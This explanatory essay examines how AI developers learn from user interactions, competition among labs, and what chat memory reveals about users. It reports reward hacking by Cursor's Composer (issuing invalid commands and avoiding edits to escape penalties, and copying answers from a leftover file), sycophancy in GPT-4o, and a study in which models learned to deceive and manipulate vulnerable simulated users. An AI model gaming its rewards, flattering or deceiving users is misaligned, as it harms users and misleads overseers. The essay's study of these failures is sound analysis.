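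Software then adjusts the weights to favour the rewarded suggestions over the rejected ones. The developer tests and releases the new version, then uses users' reactions to it in the next round of training. Each round needs reactions to the current model, because the calculation is only correct for the model that produced the suggestions. Reactions to last month's model partly concern things the current one no longer does.

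An operator with many users has an advantage because it can collect data faster. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. About 33 million requests arrive in two hours. A rival with a hundredth of the traffic would need more than a week to collect as many. It might not need as many, though, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. An average from 100 times the data is only ten times as precise.

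The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. That helps programmers who dislike interruptions, but these figures don't show that the model could write anything it couldn't write before.

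### One repair and one thumbs-up

Suppose a programmer asks an agent why an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice. The agent reads the code, changes two lines and runs the shop's 40 tests. Three fail because the change broke refunds. The agent changes a third line and all 40 pass. The programmer reviews the changes, renames a variable and keeps the rest. The changed lines are still in the code ten days later.

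This gives the operator several separate judgements of the same work. The failed tests show that the first attempt was wrong, and roughly where. The result of the final test run does not depend on anyone's politeness or mood. The programmer had money at stake, so she had reason to look carefully. The variable she renamed shows what she would have preferred.

If the employee who asked ChatGPT for help with a complaint to human resources gives the draft a thumbs-up, she is judging it before she has sent it. The letter may flatter her side of the story but fail to resolve her complaint, and OpenAI will probably never find out how human resources replied. Her thumbs-up also applies to the whole letter, so it doesn't show which sentence she liked.

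Accepted code can still be bad, because tests miss errors, as the SWE-bench example showed, and tired programmers approve changes they haven't read. But acceptance is much better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, which is probably why the best public accounts of live retraining come from a coding company.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor later used the method for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor first collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from sessions with the current version. Software then extracts rewards from the users' responses and adjusts all of the model's weights. Finally, Cursor runs its tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

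In a comparison between groups of users, Composer 1.5's code stayed in people's projects 2.28% more often after this training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the wait for an answer fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting rates, so it's hard to say how much difference a programmer would notice. The gains are respectable for a product that people use all day, but they would presumably be larger if the model had learned a new kind of work from its users.

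Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid being penalized. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

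Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done won't put up with it. This seems right for programmers with a broken shop, but it is less convincing when the user enjoys the result.

### When users like the wrong thing

Researchers at Meta trained a model to earn more heart reactions from users. They used a million examples to train a smaller model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the one with a heavy weight received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with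 a plausible range from under 1% to nearly 19%.

The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, but the helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and by 16% in the heavy one. The models also became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the heavy version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who had typed gibberish. Han and colleagues found that the moderate version avoided such repetition, and they think a developer can balance the rewards. That's plausible, but they caught this problem because it was easy to see.

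OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but it has not shown how much of the problem came from the ratings alone. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

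The tests before release failed as a safeguard. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine, but none checked specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. OpenAI had therefore used people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked, and a model that pleases people too much will easily pass a test based on approval. The release was complete on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

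An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like chats and travel bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive, for example by claiming that a failed booking had gone through or by encouraging a user's drug habit. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Adding safety training, or using another AI to filter out bad replies, helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

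Real users are more varied than simulated ones, and commercial developers combine feedback with other rewards, so this experiment shows that a model can learn this behavior but not how often that would happen. A test like OpenAI's would probably not detect such a model, because in a trial with 1,000 people, only 20 would get terrible advice, and they would give it top ratings. Unlike deliberate persuasion, this can happen without anyone intending it.

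### What ordinary conversations can teach

Training on ratings alone ignores most of what users write. A complaint that an answer is too long, for example, shows what was wrong with it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train on these messages. After a model answers, they run it again on the same question with the user's next message added as a hint. The model often does better with the hint, and the training teaches it to answer that way without it.

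For each word of the original answer, the method computes

*A* = log *p*(word, with the user's next message) − log *p*(word, without it),

where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. Suppose a user asks for yes or no only, the model adds a sentence of explanation, and the user objects. With the objection in view, the model might give a word of the explanation a probability of 10% instead of 40%. *A* is then about −1.4 (the natural logarithm of a quarter), and training makes the word less likely next time. The "yes" is unaffected or becomes more likely. A thumbs-down would have penalised the whole answer.

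Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. The scores below are before and after training:

| Model | Chat answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard technical prompts (ArenaHard-v2) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
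| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small, and they are larger for how the models respond than for what they know. But 14,000 conversations is a tiny number compared with how many people have with ChatGPT. The users had been talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than to any of these models, so people's reactions to one company's system can improve another's. That weakens the advantage of having the users, at least if the conversations are public, as these were.

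Researchers disagree about how useful such feedback is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback helped models on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the usual way of measuring improvement is at fault. They asked models to revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without showing them the complaint. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model 53% and 26%. They then gave a strong AI judge the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

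I'd be cautious about the exact percentages. An AI decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and on real conversations it agreed with a human checker only slightly better than chance (a score of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). The task also favours a model that has seen the complaint, and the experiment revised answers without changing any weights. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest that AI judges, which developers increasingly use instead of people because they are cheap, tend to miss the same faults that a model can't find for itself. If this holds up, it is important because users would supply something that more computing power doesn't.

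### Continual learning in late 2026

In *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise* (2026), Yu Su, an Ohio State professor who runs an AI agent company, defines continual learning broadly as "adaptive compression of experience into reusable structures for future behavior". These structures can be weights, but also notes, graphs or written procedures, so companies can mean very different things when they announce continual learning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both vaguely promised some form of it for 2026.

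Most people today have memory, which doesn't change the model's weights. Ordinary training on chats does change them, but the user who taught the model something may wait months for the next version. Cursor updates its model much faster, and the updates reach everyone who uses it. This still isn't the human-level learning on the job that Patel forecast might take another 5 to 10 years. Each update combines the reactions of many programmers, so it can teach the model a habit that most of them like, but it won't teach it how one particular shop calculates tax.

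Su thinks no single model could hold all such local knowledge, because companies set up the same software differently. He says a model that only becomes more intelligent would be the "world's smartest novice", working everything out afresh each time. He expects agents to need to learn both in their weights and outside them, and says nobody yet knows how best to combine the two. Much as Patel does, he hopes that specialised agents will pass on what they learn to a general model. His company, NeoCognition, works on this problem, which gives him a reason to be optimistic about it.

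### Many teachers, one set of weights

One obstacle is forgetting. A model uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that improves one can damage another. The smallest model in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiment got much better at chat and slightly worse at hard technical prompts, and Meta's friendlier models became less helpful. Developers limit the damage by keeping each change small and testing before release. Su describes this as a trade-off between reliability and plasticity, because smaller changes also limit how much the model learns.

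Another problem is noise. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI to sort real complaints, it judged that only 48% contained a lesson for everyone who might ask the same question. A person who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan has revealed only their own diet. If a developer trains the shared model on such remarks, it will give worse pasta recipes to users who aren't vegan. Averaging over many users removes much of the noise, but it also removes rare lessons, which should give a large operator its advantage, as the example of the 100,000 copies showed.

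Some users will also poison the data on purpose. At Meta's rate, a million messages receive about 1,000 hearts. Someone who used fake accounts to add 100 hearts to replies recommending a certain vitamin would supply about 9% of the total. Operators can look for suspicious accounts, but honest users can bias a model as well. People rarely give hearts to refusals, so Meta's heart predictor gave lower scores to correct refusals. Filtering the training examples barely helped, and Meta relied on its separate safety reward instead.

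A model trained to predict what users wrote may also leak private text, because it is being trained to reproduce their words. Training on rewards is probably safer, since a reward is only a number, but the replies it strengthens may quote the user. Companies can let secrets into the training data by mistake, even their own. Cursor admits in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an unfair advantage of unknown size on the company's own test. Separately, operators may not have permission to train on customers' data at all.

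### Practice tasks or users

Cursor has more experience of live retraining than almost anyone who has written about it, but it gives most of the credit for its models to other methods. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained it further on a large quantity of code and then on simulated programming sessions, with rewards based mainly on whether the code was correct and well written. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the next model used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

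Models can cheat on these tasks too. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function's details from a leftover file instead of working them out. Cursor can make such tasks in any quantity and at any difficulty, but it can't do the same with customers' requests. Later in training, the model was solving most of its existing problems and needed harder ones. Ordinary users mostly make simple requests, and a model learns little from a request it can already handle. Cursor even trained Composer 2.5 with a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' hint method, using hints Cursor constructed instead of users' complaints.

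Usage data does help a developer decide which tasks to train its model on. Cursor built its test, CursorBench, from real sessions, which differed greatly from the public tests. The typical request was 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 on the public tests, and the typical solution changed 181 lines of code instead of 7 to 10. However, those sessions came from Cursor's own engineers, so although a company needs some real users to learn this, it does not need a billion.

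The largest known use of interaction data in training was for Grok 4.5, which Cursor and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released in July 2026. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that record how programmers and agents work together. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, and Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. SpaceX also gained customers and engineers in the purchase, so the price is a poor measure of what the data was worth.

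The results also leave open whether AI models can learn from their users at scale. SpaceXAI said that Grok 4.5 beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not their largest and latest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Besides user data, the training run included difficult constructed problems, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build without AI. Cursor has not published a comparison with a model trained without the user data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* credits a larger base model and longer training on tasks that take many hours, and doesn't mention user data.

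Models can acquire lasting skills from use, but in late 2026 those skills are modest. The measured gains from live use are mostly a few per cent, and they mostly concern tone, timing and when to leave the user alone. The published evidence suggests that harder skills come mainly from existing text, paid experts and constructed tasks. I am less confident of this for OpenAI and Google, which have far more conversations than Cursor and publish less about what they do with them.

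The balance could change as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. They also note that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so models can learn things from live use that simulations miss. That should matter most in work like sales or handling complaints, where nobody can write tests for a good result. But in those jobs the operator is also least likely to learn how the work turned out.

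## Whether the largest user base has produced the best model

If user data strongly improved AI models, the company with the most users should have built clearly better models than its rivals. OpenAI has had far more users than most of them since it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the period is a rough natural test of the data feedback loop, although the companies also differed in many other ways.

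### How OpenAI's rivals caught up

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that ChatGPT accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI models at the end of 2023. Microsoft's products, which relied on OpenAI's GPT-4, accounted for another 30%, and Google for 7%. The two economists had also found GPT-4 well ahead in quality in September 2023, but fourteen months later 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4.

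By November 2024, OpenAI's lead in quality had nearly disappeared, though it still had by far the most users. In the LMSYS ranking, people vote on which of two models better answered their request, and the votes determine each model's score. A model that scores Δ points higher than another has a 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) chance of giving the preferred answer. OpenAI's best model was 37 points above Google's, so people would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI, which was less than two years old, came third.

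In 2026 OpenAI lost first place on the Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking that combines tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work. Its GPT-5.2 led in January, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June, the index's publisher, Artificial Analysis (2026), reported in July. By November, OpenAI had the second-ranked model, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

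| 2026 | First place | Next | ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 (51) | Claude Opus 4.5 (49) | 900 million (February) |
| July | Claude Fable 5 (60) | GPT-5.6 Sol (59), Kimi K3 (57) | nearly 1 billion |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53 each) | Claude Opus 5 (51) | about 1 billion |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) | 1.2 billion |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra (62), Gemini 4 Carbon (60) | 1.2 billion |

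Scores from different months are not always comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests that have become too easy. Fable 5 scored 60 in July but 50 on September's version.

Other rankings put OpenAI first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index of the research group Epoch AI, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but that Claude did better on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. The two companies are close enough that which one ranks first depends on the test.

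OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic. There seems to be no public count of Claude's users to compare with OpenAI's, but Anthropic would very likely have announced it if Claude had a billion. Anthropic is also better known for selling to businesses and programmers than for a mass-market chatbot. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, came third in July, ahead of Google and Meta, whose services have billions of users.

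### What the comparison leaves open

This record is strong evidence against a loop so powerful that the company with the most users must win, but much weaker evidence against a modest benefit from user data. For example, if OpenAI had 20 times as many conversations to learn from as Anthropic, and each doubling of the data added half a point on the index (both figures are invented), OpenAI's advantage from about 4.3 doublings would be roughly two points. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, and Google's best score rose by ten points in three weeks. Changes of that size could easily hide a two-point advantage.

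The number of users may also be a poor measure of useful data, since programmers' sessions give much clearer feedback than casual chats. About eleven in twelve ChatGPT users don't pay, so many of them probably never use OpenAI's strongest model or give it a difficult job. If Anthropic's smaller base of programmers produces better training data than OpenAI's larger user base, a data feedback loop could explain Claude's strength in software engineering. That strength could also come from Anthropic putting more effort into programming, and we can't use the rankings to distinguish between these explanations.

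Rankings of released models also don't show everything a company has. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November one was clearly stronger than Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's internal measure. OpenAI also had an unreleased model from November.

### Methods matter more than users, so far

Anthropic attributes most of its progress to better methods. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test better methods.

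Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心. A company can therefore produce the best available model without having the most users or doing training runs as large as people had assumed.

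However, if researchers count every improvement that extra computing power doesn't explain as "algorithmic progress", they may include better training data, and some of that could come from users. The curves that Kaplan and OpenAI published don't show whether user data contributed, because they track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it becomes an assistant. Ratings and corrections from users mostly enter later, during training by trial and reward, which doesn't affect that loss.

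Anthropic may also benefit from the loop that Forethought describes, in which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an independent analysis reported by AP (2026). Korinek and Vipra also think this loop could let a leading laboratory widen its lead. The loop requires good researchers and computing power but not a billion customers, and a laboratory can run it on an unreleased model.

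### How deployment helps competitors

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, see less of how people use their models. Even so, one of these models, Kimi K3, was only three points behind the leader in July. Its score of 57 was one point more than the second-best model of any kind had scored five weeks earlier.

The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model looks much larger on newer tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index in October, the gap grew from 3 points to 12. Even 12 points understates it, because that figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) as open-weight, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

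Most of the new index relies on private questions or answers, which developers can't practise on, so the old tests may have overstated the open models' abilities. The new index also contains more scientific work. On one set of research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but it beat every other model on a test of command-line work. Its developer has caught up in only some skills, as one might expect of a company that copies what it can see.

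A developer can copy a strong model by distillation, which means sending it many questions, keeping the good replies and training its own model to give similar ones. If the developer could see the probability *p*(*w*) that the strong model gives each possible next word *w*, it would train its own model's probabilities *q*(*w*) to minimize −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Customers normally see only the words the model produces, so the developer needs more examples to learn the same thing.

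A competitor can copy a good answer for less than the developer spent finding it. Suppose a model in training solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. Its developer pays for all 100 attempts and for some way to recognise the correct solution. After release, a competitor can buy a solution for the price of one request, or a few if the model still makes mistakes.

Distillation also lets a rival benefit from another company's users. If millions of programmers help a model learn to write better code, its replies improve, and anyone with an account can collect them. A million questions and answers might be a useful training set, but the requests would be hard to notice among those of 1.2 billion people. The operator can look for suspicious accounts, forbid copying in its terms and hide the model's reasoning, but it can't hide the answers because they are what it sells.

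A copy of this kind learns only from answers to the questions its developer thought to ask, not from how users reacted to those answers. An operator that fears copying could delay release, but it would then lose the lessons from users that Patel expects to matter so much. Releasing early gives competitors more to copy, so wide deployment helps the leader less than it would if competitors couldn't copy its model.

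### Why close competition may not last

Korinek and Vipra don't think fierce competition today rules out a monopoly later. Early digital platforms also competed for customers at a loss for years, until most gave up and the one or few survivors could raise prices. Korinek and Vipra say economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops and users' inertia helped the survivors.

Economies of scale are strong in AI because training a model costs a great deal, while each extra answer costs little. A company with twice the sales can spread the cost of training over twice as many customers. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can correct an essay, plan a holiday and check a program.

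A rough calculation shows how this could reduce the number of competitors. If customers pay *R* a year in total, a fraction *m* of that is left after the cost of running the models, and each company must spend *F* a year to stay among the leaders, the market can support about *mR*/*F* companies. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for leading models had been growing by a factor of 3.09 a year. If *F* grew at that rate while *R* only doubled each year, the number of companies would fall by about a third each year, from ten to roughly one in five years. If *R* quadrupled each year, the number would rise. Korinek and Vipra say it's unclear whether *F* or *R* will grow faster. Judging by Kaplan's figures, some outsiders have overestimated what a leading training run costs.

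OpenAI's size may help it more with price than with quality. In November its models offered most of the best combinations of score and cost on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A company that serves so many people has strong reasons to make answers cheaper, and a cheap, good model may attract more customers than the best one. A company could become dominant this way even if user data did nothing to improve its models.

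Network effects are weak in AI, as the competition sceptics pointed out. Korinek and Vipra think the data feedback loop exists, but that user data is "not the main source of quality gains". They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the company that is behind. If each extra batch of data helps much less than the one before, the smaller company gains more from its next million conversations than the leader does.

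Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, thinks economists miss something when they examine one kind of data at a time (*Layered Data, Layered Power*, 2026). Radsch distinguishes data that a company gets from its own users and operations, data it licenses, public material it collects from the web, and synthetic data. A company gains power by combining these, deciding who else may use them, and running services that constantly produce more.

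Google is her clearest example. Fifteen of its services each have more than 500 million users. People upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, often with descriptions that help a model connect words to pictures. Google trains its models on this material but has told other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms. It also pays Reddit for ongoing access to people's conversations. Microsoft has LinkedIn, Bing and GitHub, and its programming assistant brings developers back to its other services.

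Radsch describes how these advantages could reinforce one another but doesn't measure how much they improve a model. The rankings fit poorly with a strong version of her argument, because Google probably has the fullest set of layers and was third in November, while Anthropic has no search engine or social network. Her argument works better as an explanation of how a company could keep its customers. Google can put Gemini into the email and office software that people already use, whether or not it is the best model. Radsch also argues that dominance becomes more likely when a service learns both from all its users and about each one, as an assistant with memory can.

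### Keeping users without a better model

People don't seem to follow the rankings closely. OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still just short of that in late July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). ChatGPT then added 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry (*OpenAI*, 2026). During those months Anthropic's models were level with OpenAI's or slightly ahead on the Intelligence Index, but most new users probably never compared them.

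Yet people do change their habits for a new kind of product, so an entrenched company may be safer from a slightly better copy of its product than from something different. Fry said that the number of search-like requests to ChatGPT had reached about 20% of Google's. OpenAI counts any question that makes ChatGPT search the web, and some of these might never have gone to Google, but the number is still large for a company that had no search business four years earlier. In the American search experiment, hardly anyone moved to Bing without being paid.

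Memory gives users a further reason to stay. Suppose a woman has used one assistant for two years, and it has notes about her family, her work and how she likes her letters written. A rival's model would be worth $3 a month more to her, but she would need four hours to teach it the same things. If she values her time at $20 an hour, switching costs her $80, which would take about 27 months to recover. By then the rival may have lost its lead several times. Frequent changes in which model is best therefore give her less reason to switch, even though they look like healthy competition.

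Switching would be cheaper if she could take the assistant's memory with her. Memory is mostly stored text, so another company's assistant could use it too. If she could copy her notes across in ten minutes, moving would cost her a little over $3, which she would recover from using the better model in just over a month. A rival therefore has a good reason to build an import tool, but the company she is leaving has little reason to make exporting easy. Notes are also the simplest part to move. She would have to reconnect her email and calendar, and an agent's unfinished jobs might not transfer at all.

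Korinek and Vipra suggest other ways to make switching easier, such as common technical standards for business customers and services that offer several companies' models for one fee. A flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for a second assistant, though anyone can already use several on free plans. Using several assistants works well for questions, because a person can ask three chatbots about a rash and compare the answers, but it works less well for personal agents, since few people would want several agents answering the same email.

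## How much a system can learn about individuals

An operator could learn a great deal about its users even if their conversations never made its model more capable. Researchers can study ChatGPT's memory because users can download their own records and share them.

### What ChatGPT keeps

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data that 80 regular ChatGPT users had requested from OpenAI and donated. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

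Users had asked for only 84 of the entries (4%), and ChatGPT had created the rest unasked. The researchers looked for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests that used other words. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used a search that covered four languages and allowed for spelling mistakes, and still found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of the entries unasked. Its sample was 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

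In Dash and colleagues' sample, 28% of entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, which means information about an identifiable person. About 7% contained data that the law protects more strictly, most often about health. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information, such as health or religion, unless the user asked. But 7% is about 140 entries, which is more than the total number of entries users asked ChatGPT to store. If the labels are right, ChatGPT must have broken this policy dozens of times.

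Of the entries, 52% had psychological content. One recorded that a user was afraid of failing, particularly in career decisions. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries concerned what people wanted, and only 14% concerned their emotions. That emphasis suits an assistant that helps with the same projects for months.

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the entries as directly grounded in what the user had said, but that figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. It falls to 47% if we count only the message that triggered the entry. Because an entry can reuse someone's words and still get the meaning wrong, the researchers also had an AI judge compare meanings. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user who asked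 for bands like Nirvana got an entry saying that the user liked Nirvana, which is a plausible inference.

The sample was small, and everyone in it had had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT, so occasional users probably have shorter and less revealing records. The 28% could also be quite inaccurate, because GPT-4o assigned the labels. On personal data, it agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on average, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. The psychological labels are more reliable, with 93% agreement. Both studies looked at ChatGPT's older saved memories. OpenAI has since introduced a process it calls dreaming, which updates what ChatGPT remembers by processing many conversations in the background.

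Estimates of how much sensitive material people type depend heavily on what researchers count as sensitive. Zaman and Hoque found personal health data in 21% of 179,057 conversations, but they counted diet, exercise and sleep as health data. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used histories from the same donors and found personal information of some kind in 34.5% of messages. Only about 5% of those messages, or 1.8% of all messages, were mainly about physical or mental health. With about six messages per conversation, such messages could appear in at most 11% of conversations, so a good part of the 21% is probably about everyday matters such as diet and sleep.

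### Working out what nobody said

Memory mostly holds what a user has said, but a model can also infer personal details the user hasn't given, which researchers call attribute inference. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who wants help with a short email asking her manager for sick leave. She hasn't described her job, her illness or how she gets on with the manager, but a model can make a plausible guess at all three.

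Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first large test of how well language models infer personal details from text. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and in 1/240 of the time. For example, it inferred from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" that the writer lived in Melbourne. When the researchers used a commercial tool to remove place names and other giveaways, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text that should no longer mention any location.

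However, researchers produced the "right" answers by reading the same profiles, and they had picked forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The 85.5% is how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers about people who had left clues, and it would be lower for people who hadn't.

Zaman and Garimella could check guesses more reliably, because their 1,057 ChatGPT users had stated their own age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users described themselves and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how often the model's guesses for each group are right with what share of that group's members it finds.

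| | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical method | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the model correctly identified someone's country or gender, it had usually reached that answer within the first 5% of their messages, or about 20 for a typical user. The country result may be the least impressive, though it looks like the most impressive. Brazilians, for example, write in Portuguese, and the filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so it may have missed mentions of a local city or currency. On age, the model barely beat the simpler method.

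The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It recognised only half of the women and about half of the Pakistanis, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. A newer model would probably do better, but an operator that relied on guesses like these would be confidently wrong about many people, mostly from the same groups.

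Conversations are not clearly more revealing than older kinds of data. Zaman and Garimella had ChatGPT logs and Google and YouTube histories for 212 Indian users. ChatGPT logs gave the best guesses about age, education and voting, but Google searches were better for gender and income, and YouTube searches were better for religion. The best score for voting was only 0.52. Google runs Gemini, Search and YouTube, so it could in principle combine data from all three where the law allows.

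An operator can also instruct a chatbot to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out its users' location, age and sex. The simulated users had instructions not to reveal any of this, yet the chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time.

Users may mind these inferences less than one would expect. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chats, the users were generally more curious than upset, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. They were much less happy for advertisers to use the inferences than for OpenAI to. The sample is small, and people who volunteer their chat histories for a study probably care less about privacy than most users.

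### Finding the name behind the text

OpenAI usually has a user's email address, and often payment details, so it seldom needs to work out who the user is. Re-identification matters more when supposedly anonymous text reaches someone else, such as a researcher, an advertiser or a thief.

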